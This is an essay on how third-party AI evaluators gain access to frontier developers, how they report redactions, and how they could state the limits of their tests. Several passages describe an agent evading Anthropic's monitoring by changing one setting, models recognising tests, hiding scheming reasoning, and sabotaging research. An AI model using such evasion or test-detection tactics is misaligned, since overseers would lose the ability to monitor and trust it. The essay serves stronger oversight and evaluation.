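Independent researchers face a different threat. They usually test a model after its release, through an ordinary account, and may break the company's terms by trying to get past the model's safeguards. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) describes a review of seven major developers' policies, none of which fully protected such research. Companies often prohibited it, and sometimes suspended the accounts of people who reported flaws. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter calling for these policies to change.

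As a remedy, they proposed a safe harbour, a company's promise not to sue or ban people who test its models in good faith. Software companies already make similar promises to security researchers. A developer could require testers to follow rules, such as reporting a serious flaw privately before publishing it.

Unlike whistleblower law, a safe harbour can protect researchers whatever they find, because the protection depends on how they conduct the research. Someone who reports that 5,000 attempts were too few to reach a conclusion is protected as much as someone who discovers a dangerous flaw. But a safe harbour does not give anyone access to an unreleased model or a company's internal records. It also would not have helped METR with GPT-5.6 Sol, where the obstacle was a confidentiality agreement METR had signed. Its main benefit for pre-release tests is indirect, since developers may describe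 those tests more carefully if they expect independent researchers to repeat them later.

### Leaks, tactical dissent and delay

Companies have good reason to fear leaks. The design of a leading model is very valuable to competitors and foreign governments, and the Free Press Journal reports that the OpenAI dismissals followed the arrest of an engineer accused of bugging a room where the company's executives met. But most dissent would reveal far less, because a statement that a test was too short, or that the model detected that it was being tested, would be of little help to a rival.

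Some doubts, however, depend on confidential information. The leak that OpenAI was investigating concerned a design feature that could make Astra's reasoning harder to monitor, and a tester might distrust a clean result for that reason. Anthropic's rule against sharing model architectures with METR is clear, but it could prevent METR from raising the same kind of doubt. In such cases, a company could publish the fact that a tester disagrees for confidential reasons and let a few outsiders with suitable security arrangements read the full objection.

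Employees could also dissent as a tactic. Many staff at AI companies want development to slow down, and someone who opposes all new releases might object to every conclusion. Suppose that half of all conclusions rest on weak tests, and that honest testers object to 60% of those and 10% of the others. If a conclusion draws a dissent, there is an 86% chance that its test was weak. If the company also employs someone who objects to half of all conclusions regardless of quality, that chance falls to 59%. A fixed pseudonym for each dissenter would let readers see who objects to everything, although one used for years also becomes easier to trace to a person.

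A company would do better to accept a vague dissent than to demand specific reasons. It could label the dissent as vague, so that readers can give it less weight than a detailed one. Requiring specific reasons would make tactical objections harder to write, but it might also have silenced the testers who were rightly uneasy about the GPT-4o update and could not say why.

The last objection is that the procedure would slow down releases. It allows four working days and gives no one a veto, so the direct delay would be small, and staff could write most of their answers while the tests were still running. The delay would be larger if executives read a dissent and decided to run the test again, which would be a drawback for the company but is what the tester was asking for.

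## The 2026 negotiations over what embedded evaluators may publish

Employees who know that a test was weak have little legal protection if they tell an outsider. An embedded evaluator works beside those employees and can learn much of what they know, but its reports could then reveal more of the company's secrets. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised that embedded evaluators would be free to publish their findings. By early October, both were reportedly negotiating for control over the reports. Anthropic then gave up its veto over METR's reports but kept one over newer evaluators' reports.

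### What evaluators learned inside the companies

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two trials of the arrangement. In March, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Monitoring covered only traffic that the system attributed to Claude Code, so an agent could avoid it by changing a single setting. METR thought some of the weaknesses would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without technical knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Another bug had left some agents' calls unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours of METR finding it. An outsider sending prompts to a finished model would have had almost no chance of finding either problem.

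In July and August, METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI's offices. They had planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI agreed to the extra visits so that the investigators could clarify questions and address limitations identified in earlier drafts of their report. According to Reuters, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps.

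METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been lost. But they disclosed that their worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they wrote and redacted the report.

METR had made a similar admission in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, about an earlier project covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wrote that its need for good relations with companies had affected the project's design and made it slower to contest redactions, and that it had sometimes refrained from making an unflattering claim. None of the four companies had a right to approve that report, so evaluators can face some pressure even when developers have no veto.

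### From the September pledges to the October terms

In an essay calling for the industry to slow down, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting an outside team with continuing access, including desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk staff. He wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". The developer could redact material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

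These promises left the details open, and "commercially sensitive" could cover a great deal. The White House accord that the leading companies signed at the end of September included independent evaluation but did not specify how it should work. Evaluators had meanwhile set out their minimum conditions in a public letter that more than 200 researchers signed: control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

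On 13 October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said both companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. One person said that by 8 October Anthropic had changed its position in its talks with some evaluators. The companies worried that embedded staff might take secrets to rivals. They were discussing whether to have employees watch the evaluators work, and whether to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

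Both companies disputed parts of the story. Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. But it confirmed that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

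Neither reply contradicts the central claim about 5 October. Anthropic described its "current" conversations, and OpenAI could lack approval rights over the full text and still remove a crucial paragraph. But the story relies on anonymous sources, who may have hoped publicity would improve the evaluators' terms.

METR published its own proposals the next day, asking developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. On 15 October Anthropic announced its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it would give evaluators deep access and have them share evidence and reasoned conclusions.

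### Anthropic's three tiers

The table shows the system Anthropic is developing, as Reuters described it.

| Tier | Access | Who approves publication | Permitted redactions | Evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Anthropic | No fixed limit, since Anthropic can withhold approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | The evaluator | Redactions that the evaluator can publicly challenge | None named |
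| Third | Similar to an employee's | The evaluator | Narrowly defined categories, which the evaluator can publicly challenge | METR |

The table omits Faculty, Accenture's AI business, because Anthropic had not announced Faculty's tier. Anthropic said only that its partnerships, other than the one with METR, were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices, but it can require redactions in defined categories. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, METR can say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether METR agrees with the redactions, without revealing the material.

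CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture as things Anthropic may redact, while Reuters' later version calls all three off limits to METR. The difference matters because METR can tell readers whether its conclusion depends on a redacted design it has seen, but may not know whether a design it never saw affects its conclusion.

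METR had already tried out the right to comment on redactions. In March, it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, including all five redactions (METR, 2026). Anthropic had attributed four of them to intellectual property, but METR noted that one of the four contained commercially sensitive information and no intellectual property. It also said Anthropic should have given operational security as a further reason for the fifth. METR thought all five redactions were reasonable overall, and readers could trust that judgement more because METR had been free to disagree.

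### Whether each tier allows an evaluator to say what it lacked

For an evaluator with an inconclusive result, a crucial sentence may be "we were not given what we needed to answer this".

A first-tier evaluator can put that sentence in a draft, but Anthropic can delay the report, ask for a change or refuse to approve it. Readers might then see a report without the sentence or no report at all. An evaluator who sees only one part of the company's work may also not know which records would have settled the question.

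SecureBio has another reason to be tactful. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights afterwards. SecureBio must decide how bluntly to describe the limits of its access while Anthropic is deciding whether to increase it. Trying out a new partner is reasonable, but Anthropic could do so without controlling how SecureBio describes those limits.

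In the second tier, the evaluator can publish the sentence without approval. Anthropic probably could not justify redacting it, since it reveals no secret. Anthropic might redact the description of what was missing, such as the name of an internal monitoring system, and the evaluator could object in public. Unless the contract sets a deadline, Anthropic could also delay the report until after a launch while it decides what to redact.

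METR has similar publication rights in the third tier but sees enough of the company to describe precisely what it could not examine. It told Reuters (*Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*) that its report would "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations" of its work. If METR cannot look at a model's architecture, it can say so and explain that it therefore cannot tell whether the model's reasoning is as easy to monitor as the company believes.

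The difference between tiers also affects how to read a report that mentions no missing access. Suppose, using invented figures, that evaluators lack access they need in 40% of reviews, and that a third-tier evaluator reports this 90% of the time. If a third-tier report mentions no missing access, there is still a 6% chance that some was missing. If a first-tier evaluator manages to disclose this only 30% of the time, the chance is 32%. Each report should therefore state the evaluator's tier on the first page.

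### What OpenAI has allowed

OpenAI's terms are harder to compare because it has not announced similar tiers. On 22 October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents for misaligned behaviour, and had found new vulnerabilities. OpenAI therefore allowed outsiders to publish that its safeguards had weaknesses. The four assessors that signed agreements with OpenAI in November have more restricted access than METR's team at Anthropic, so they are more likely to need the sentence about missing access.

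The Hugging Face investigation is a useful precedent for these negotiations. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the investigation's report except an agreed description of its scope and terms. Under such a clause, investigators can safely report how many days they had and which systems the agreement excluded. But the agreed description might not cover a gap they discover halfway through, such as a missing set of transcripts. Extending the exception to every access request the company refuses would be safer.

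OpenAI's promise to let evaluators disclose major redactions does not cover information they had no access to, because only information an evaluator has can be redacted.

### The redactions of November 2026

On 5 November METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, with access to results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

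METR finished its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after Anthropic announced the three tiers, but the redaction terms were broader than those Anthropic described on 15 October. According to the report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

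METR was free to publish its main conclusions and its doubts about them. It saw no obstacle that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but said that it was not confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the study. As thezvi points out, Anthropic had redacted the analysis of those obstacles. Readers know that METR is unsure, but they cannot examine the evidence behind its uncertainty and form their own view. METR conceded that the study did not make its evidence transparent.

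In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR published a conclusion less comfortable for Anthropic. It agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already. METR's reports on OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had contained no comparable challenge. However, the Anthropic review covered models that were nearly four months old, so it does not show whether METR could publish a similar doubt in the week before a launch.

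### Why developers redact

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the November redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he said that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, increasing the risks that worried METR. He also said that METR had complete independence to form its conclusions, and that the study was separate from Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators.

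The argument about a roadmap is reasonable for a study of how to speed up AI research, but weaker for most statements about a test's limits, which would help a rival very little. The difficult cases are those where the same fact is both a trade secret and evidence about risk. Someone familiar with past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. For example, the amount of computing power behind a test could help readers judge how thorough it was, but it could also help competitors estimate what the developer can afford.

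Outsiders also cannot tell whether Anthropic removed a passage to slow its rivals' research or to protect its own advantage, since the same redaction serves both purposes. A second evaluator with access to the full text could judge whether the redactions were necessary and whether the conclusions followed from the hidden evidence.

That would still leave the public relying on experts' judgement, and Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field is too young for this. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and they cannot develop safety standards from judgements whose basis is hidden. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. Her argument applies especially to inconclusive results, because other researchers can design a better test only if they know how the last one failed.

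### Proposals for stating the limits of access

Charnock and colleagues propose that embedded evaluators get the same access as the developer's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. The developer would grant requests for further information by default and give a specific reason for any refusal. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter and disclose its main limitations and whether any redactions affected its conclusions. The developer would publish a response stating which recommendations it would adopt and when. Evaluators could take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board or another oversight body.

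The rule on refusals would be particularly useful for reporting an inconclusive test. An evaluator could write that it had asked for the records of a training run and that the developer had refused, and then give the developer's reason. The developer would find that harder to dismiss than a general complaint about access. Charnock and colleagues would require the developer to share its reasons with the evaluator but not with the public, so the contract should also guarantee the evaluator's right to publish them.

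They also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer block the findings as long as the public learned the purpose and dates of the review. More companies might then agree to take part, but a reader who saw only the dates could mistake a suppressed report for one that found no problems. Charnock and colleagues recommend a guarantee that developers cannot block findings.

Continuous access could prevent some inconclusive results. An evaluator with a fixed number of days has to stop even if the main question is still open, while a permanent team can rerun a faulty test the following month and report in the meantime that it is still working on the answer.

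Apollo Research's proposals focus on training. Apollo argues that a model's tendency to scheme can grow during training and then become hidden, because the model learns to omit the reasoning or phrase it innocently. Tests of the finished model could then miss it. As an easy first step, Apollo suggests that evaluators supply tests for developers to run on their own intermediate checkpoints. This would expose few secrets and need not delay a release. But the evaluator would depend on the developer to run the tests properly, and should tell readers that it had not run them itself.

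### Why better terms may not be enough

Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their evaluators and, unless a contract prevents it, can decline to renew an arrangement that has become uncomfortable. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators understand, even if nobody tells them, that something is expected of them in return for such access. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors at the largest banks. But a bank cannot send its inspectors away, because their authority comes from the law. A contract that ran for several years and required the developer to publish its reasons for ending it early would bring an evaluator closer to an inspector's position.

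Working with a developer's staff every day may also soften an evaluator's judgement. Someone who eats lunch with the people who built a test may be reluctant to write that it was useless, and may hope to work with them one day. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating staff and requiring a waiting period before an evaluator can join the developer or a competitor, as bank supervisors and auditors do. Both measures are hard to sustain in a field with few experts, and rotation also removes people just as they begin to understand the company's systems. An easier remedy is to have colleagues who work outside the company review the findings from time to time.

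Some of the security measures under discussion could weaken the evaluators further. If a company employee watches every interview, staff will be less willing to mention a fault in a test, especially after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. That is a good reason to accept METR's request for private interviews. A ban on working at two companies at once would make more sense for individuals than for organisations. If it applied to organisations, METR would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and would then depend much more on the one it chose.

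Even with complete freedom to publish, six people can examine only a small part of what Anthropic does. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and that something will go unreviewed. Krell's company sells security services and he has no inside knowledge of the arrangement, but it is hard to dispute that six people cannot review everything. METR's reports will need to distinguish the systems its staff checked from those Anthropic would not let them check and those they had no time to check.

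## Rules that would require evaluators and developers to state what a test could not show

METR has promised to describe the limits of its work at Anthropic, but most evaluators and developers can choose how much to say about what their tests can't show. Several laws and standards now require or recommend some account of a test's limits. None of them requires the statement "this test cannot settle the question", and a general caveat would satisfy most of them. Financial auditors have long had a rule that requires them to say so when they don't have enough evidence to reach a conclusion.

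### Five sets of rules

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce the largest risks. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, sets out one way to comply. California's *SB 53* (2025) is binding law.

The other three are voluntary. A network of independent evaluation organisations, whose launch Transluce announced in *AI Evaluator Forum*, issued a standard called AEF-1. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published guidance in 2026 called *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Nine countries and the EU use the network to coordinate their government institutes' work on testing.

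| Rules | Main duty | Who bears it | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Justify in a report why the risks are acceptable, with safety margins, test results and the resources testers had | Developers that sign | The EU's AI Office | None for breaking the Code itself; for breaking the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 | Publish summaries of risk assessments and their results; make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million (the ban on false statements also covers smaller ones) | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation, for the large developers only |
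| AEF-1 | Meet minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency | Evaluators that adopt it | No public authority | None in law |
| STREAM | Meet 28 reporting criteria, including what scores would show that a danger is present or absent | Developers that adopt it | Anyone who grades the report | A low grade |
| Network guidance | Report uncertainty, and any suspicion of a test that the model voices | Third-party evaluators, voluntarily | No public authority | None in law |

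### What each would get a developer to admit

Under the EU Code, a developer may release a model only after judging the risks acceptable with a safety margin. The margin must allow for weaknesses in the tests, such as a failure to draw out the model's full ability. An inconclusive test should therefore call for a wider margin, which the developer may be unable to justify. But the developer chooses the margin, which only has to be "appropriate". It could write that it had allowed for uncertainty in its evaluations without naming any test.

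The AI Office can check that sentence against the test evidence. It receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them, along with all the relevant results and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five samples can reveal a problem that occurs throughout a test but will usually miss a rare one. If a model's outputs include open suspicion of a test in 80% of runs, there is a 99.97% chance that at least one of five random samples will show it. If the model cheats in 1% of runs, the chance is only about 5%.

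The public gets much less information. A developer has to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and the summary needs only "high-level descriptions" of the results. The AI Office could therefore know that a test was inconclusive without the model's users knowing.

The Code also sets no fixed minimum time for testing. Developers must give testers enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, and the Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of what suits most risks and methods. A developer that allowed four days would not automatically be in breach, but it would have to describe the resources it had provided, and the AI Office could ask why four days were enough.

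Two other provisions deal more directly with missing evidence. A developer that looks for a qualified outside evaluator and can't find one must take the extra uncertainty into account when it judges the risks. A developer must also update its report if it learns after release that its tests were a poor guide to real behaviour, for example because the model had recognised them as tests, and this seriously undermines the case for release. The Code has no specific rule for an evaluator who takes part but cannot reach a conclusion, as happened to Apollo Research with Claude Opus 4.6.

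SB 53 requires less. A large developer has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. "We tested for X and found no evidence of it" would count as a summary of results, even if the test was weak. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written just before the bill passed, notes that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. To meet opponents' concerns, legislators had already dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

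The ban on misleading statements is more promising. A developer might well break it by announcing that it had ruled out a danger after its own testers had said they couldn't rule it out. But legislators exempted statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so a company that sincerely read too much into a weak test could try to rely on that exemption. The ban also applies only to what a developer says, so the safest response may be to make few claims and explain little.

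STREAM comes closest to requiring developers to state what a test could not show. To earn full credit on one criterion, a developer must state which scores would indicate that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and whether it chose them before running the test. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice test on laboratory troubleshooting. A score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert ability. A higher score would be minor evidence that the model has it, and would call for more testing. A developer that had published those ranges and then got a score of 75% could not claim that the result ruled out expert ability without contradicting itself. OpenAI published no such ranges for its biology tests of o3.

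STREAM's criteria also cover how long staff had to interpret the results before release and any notable disagreement over the interpretation. But a developer can ignore the criterion on score ranges and still satisfy the others. STREAM also grades only the reporting, so a full account of a poor test can earn top marks. McCaslin and colleagues wrote this version for chemical and biological benchmarks, not for tests of whether a model will misbehave, where evaluation awareness does the most damage.

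Under the network's guidance, if a model's output mentions that it may be in a test, evaluators should report this beside the results and discuss how it might affect them. They should not treat the absence of such remarks as proof that the model did not suspect a test. Apollo reported that Opus 4.6 often mentioned being tested, but Apollo gave no rate. Even a voluntary rule like this one would have helped if it had also required a figure. The guidance covers automated tests, mostly of capability, and excludes tests of a model's tendencies. It also leaves out the interpretation of results, which is where an evaluator would have to say that a question remains open.

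*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a broader companion piece from Canada's innovation department, ISED, lists the minimum that evaluators should share, including caveats on how to interpret the results, statistical uncertainty, and the evaluator's conflicts of interest. It recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. A model that gets 83 of 100 questions right might score anywhere from 74% to 89% on similar questions. This advice needs care when a test finds nothing, because one common formula then gives an interval of zero width, as though the test had proved the behaviour impossible.

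AEF-1 deals mainly with the conditions under which evaluators work. Knowing those conditions helps readers, but an evaluator can report that it had only a short time to test without saying whether that kept the test from answering the main question.

A statement of a test's limits is too general to be useful if it would be equally true in a report on a much stronger test. The sentence about limited assurances in the summaries of METR's work on both GPT-4.5 and o3 was too general by this standard. A regulator could find such repeated sentences by comparing a company's reports with text-matching software.

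### What an auditor does without enough evidence

Auditors check whether a company's accounts give a fair picture of its finances. International Standard on Auditing 705, which many countries use, sets out what they must do if they cannot get enough evidence. If an auditor cannot count the stock in one warehouse, and the possible error is large but confined to that item, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which means that the accounts are fair except for the possible effects of the missing evidence. If a fire has destroyed most of the company's records, errors could affect the accounts as a whole. The auditor then has to issue a disclaimer, expressing no opinion and explaining why.

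Auditors also warn in ordinary reports that an audit is not guaranteed to find every error, but this general caveat appears beside a clean opinion and doesn't change it. A disclaimer replaces the opinion, so an auditor cannot give a clean opinion and mention the problem only in the small print.

The standard also covers managers who withhold records. The auditor must ask them to stop, tell the board, and look for the evidence elsewhere. If that fails and the missing evidence could affect the accounts as a whole, the auditor must resign if possible and otherwise disclaim an opinion.

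Accounts that carry an auditor's disclaimer do not meet the US Securities and Exchange Commission's filing requirements, and Hong Kong's stock exchange normally suspends trading in the company's shares. Managers therefore have a strong reason to find the missing evidence before the auditor signs.

AI evaluators have no agreed equivalent. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include the leading developers. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims or build confidence in them. An evaluator brought in to do that needs an equally official way to report that it could not confirm the claim. System cards could use the auditors' four categories for this.

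| Audit opinion | When an auditor gives it | Equivalent in a system card |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The evidence is sufficient and shows no important error | The tests rule out the danger |
| Qualified | There is an important gap or error, confined to one area | The tests rule out the danger except in a named situation, such as when the model has internet access |
| Disclaimer | The evidence is insufficient, and the gap could affect the whole | The tests cannot settle the question |
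| Adverse | Important errors run through the accounts | The evidence contradicts the developer's conclusion |

Apollo's statement on Opus 4.6 was in effect a disclaimer. METR disclaimed its own measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol and then gave an opinion based on other evidence. Neither disclaimer automatically affected the model's release.

It is difficult to decide what effect a disclaimer should have. Testers would be less willing to issue one if it always blocked a model's release, but developers could ignore one that had no effect. A rule could instead let the developer release the model for the uses the evidence supports, treat the model as having crossed the threshold for all other uses, and set a date for a better test.

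The rules would also have to make an unsupported clean conclusion more expensive than an honest disclaimer. SB 53's penalty is too small for that. Its maximum for one violation is $1 million, which is the cost of about 14 hours of delay in the earlier invented example, where a delayed launch cost $50 million a month. A developer would do better financially to overclaim and pay the penalty, even if it were certain to get caught. The AI Act's maximum fine is large enough to change that calculation, but it applies to breaches of the Act, not to misleading wording by itself.

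Auditing is a limited guide in one respect, because evaluators have no accepted standard for how much evidence about misalignment is enough. Auditors have detailed accounting rules to check against and long experience of judging whether evidence is sufficient, and most countries license them. A strict evaluator might have to disclaim every conclusion about a model as alert to tests as Claude Mythos 5.2. If every model got a disclaimer, regulators would have to halt all releases or start ignoring disclaimers. Evaluators can reduce this problem by also stating how much the evidence does show, which often takes only a short calculation.

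### A limitation statement worked out in full

Suppose a developer tests whether its model sabotages safety research. It gives the model 300 tasks with an opportunity for sabotage, and the model takes none of them. (The figures in this example are invented.)

If the model's true rate of sabotage is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

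1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 300 runs the bound is about 1%. A quick approximation is to divide three by the number of runs.

Suppose the model wrote in 240 of the runs that it might be in a test. Those runs may show only how it behaves when it thinks somebody is watching. The remaining 60 runs give an upper bound of about 5%, so the bound depends heavily on which runs the tester counts.

| What the tester counts | Number | 95% upper bound |
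|---|---|---|
| All runs | 300 | 1.0% |
| Runs without written suspicion | 60 | 4.9% |
| The same, minus 20 in which the model's internal states suggest suspicion | 40 | 7.2% |
| Distinct scenarios among the 60 runs, if repeats of a scenario always turn out alike | 6 | 39% |

Ignoring the 240 runs completely is cautious, because some models misbehave even when they suspect a test. When Apollo inserted thoughts about testing into o3's reasoning, o3's rate of covert action fell by only about a quarter. If suspicion had the same effect here, the 240 runs would count as about 182 ordinary ones, and the bound would be 1.2%. But o3 is a different model and Apollo ran a different test, so the developer would need to measure the effect for itself before using that figure.

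The 60 runs may also be a misleading sample, because a model is more likely to suspect a test when the stakes are high and the opportunity for sabotage is obvious. The runs without suspicion might then be mostly dull tasks, on which even a model inclined to sabotage would have little reason to act. The 5% bound would then apply only to such tasks.

The developer could publish the following statement:

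> We cannot determine from this test whether the model would sabotage safety research when it believes the work is real. We gave the model 300 research tasks that it could have sabotaged and found no sabotage. In 240 runs, the model wrote that it might be in a test. We do not rely on those runs because we have not measured how suspicion changes its behaviour. If the model sabotaged 5% of tasks like the other 60, we would have had about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. We do not know whether those 60 tasks resemble real work. Only four of them involved high stakes, compared with 150 of the other 240. The model may also have had suspicions that it did not write down. This result supports using the model for research inside the company if a qualified person checks all its work before anyone relies on it. It does not support letting the model work unsupervised, letting it change the systems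 that monitor it, or claiming publicly that it is unlikely to sabotage research. We had 12 working days for this test. To reach a conclusion, we would need about 300 clean runs on tasks taken from real work, with no sign of suspicion in the model's reasoning or internal states. We will publish the result of a second test by 1 March. Three of the four people who ran this test agree with this statement. The fourth thinks that the 240 runs deserve some weight.

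Unlike a bound alone, the statement ties the evidence to particular decisions. If the model carried out 10,000 tasks a month, a sabotage rate of 5% would mean 500 acts of sabotage. A reviewer who caught 98% of them would still miss 10, so even supervised use depends on how good the review is. Without a reviewer, the original bound of 1% would have allowed 100 acts a month, so the developer would have had a weak case for unsupervised use even if the model had suspected nothing.

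The developer could get the 300 requested runs in which the model doesn't suspect a test more easily by making the tasks more realistic than by repeating the same ones. With the same tasks, the model would suspect a test in about four runs out of five, so the developer would need about 1,500 runs. If more realistic tasks kept the model from suspecting a test in 60% of runs, 500 would be enough.

An auditor who disclaims an opinion generally has to omit the usual section on key audit matters, because that detail could make the accounts look more credible than they are. Developers should keep the details in a system card, since other researchers need them to design better tests, but they can put the disclaimer first so that readers know the results are inconclusive before they see reassuring ones.

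### How such a rule could fail

The most likely failure is boilerplate, because companies required to publish a limitation statement can find wording that offends nobody and reuse it every time. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this in STREAM by replacing vague questions with concrete ones. For example, they ask about the question-writers' experience and whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key, rather than asking a developer to describe how it developed a test. A rule on limits could similarly require the number of working days, the model version, the rate of voiced suspicion, an upper bound, and the decisions that the result does and does not support.

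ISED warns, however, that overly rigid approaches can encourage gaming, and UK AISI reports that the institutes have not yet settled how flexible report templates should be. A few compulsory figures followed by free text would be a reasonable compromise. The figures make reports comparable, and the free text leaves room to describe faults that the form's designers did not anticipate.

Lawyers may weaken the statement before anyone outside the company reads it. For example, a lawyer worried about a lawsuit might change a tester's "we cannot tell" to "we found no evidence". SB 53 requires a developer to describe and justify its redactions and to keep the original text for five years, but that duty would probably not apply to rewording a draft. A better rule would make the company keep the testers' draft and let a regulator compare it with the published version. Lawyers could still remove trade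 secrets, but the testers would have to approve any other change to the conclusion.

The law could also give companies' lawyers a reason to want testers to describe a test's limitations specifically. US securities law protects companies from some lawsuits over their forecasts if the forecasts come with "meaningful cautionary statements", and courts have refused to accept boilerplate. Under a law like SB 53, a state could similarly treat a specific statement of a test's limitations as evidence of good faith, but not a general caveat.

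A developer could also run fewer tests so that it has fewer results to qualify. SB 53 leaves room for this because it covers assessments that a developer makes under its own framework, and a modest framework produces few of them. The EU Code sets a minimum by requiring every developer that signs it to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also use methods at least as good as the state of the art. A rule on limitation statements could build on that by requiring an entry for each risk and treating "not tested" as a disclaimer with the same consequences as any other, so that a developer would gain nothing by skipping a test.

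That would not stop a developer from reporting only its best results. The usual remedy in science is preregistration, in which researchers record their plans before they collect data. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes this as best practice for AI evaluations. A developer could give its list of planned tests to a government institute, which would check after the model's release that the system card accounted for each one. Staff would still need to try out ideas informally, so the duty should cover only the tests they plan to use as evidence.

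The most serious objection is that limitation statements might help people who want to misuse a model. The risk depends on what the test was for. "Our biology test was too easy to show whether the model can help make a weapon" would hardly help an attacker, but "We did not test our safeguards against requests in the following languages" is close to a set of instructions. Statements about whether a model recognised that it was being tested carry a different risk. If a developer publishes the clues that made its test recognisable, the text may end up in the training data of later models, which could then become better at recognising tests.

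ISED suggests giving different amounts of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as government institutes, and to the developer, which needs to know about every weakness to fix it. STREAM lets a developer leave a hazardous detail out of its public report if the developer gives the detail to an independent body and publishes that body's statement about it. For the untested languages, the public version could read: "We did not test one important group of attacks on our safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute has the details and agrees that this gap prevents a rule-out." This wording would show readers how the gap affects the conclusion without revealing to attackers which languages were untested.

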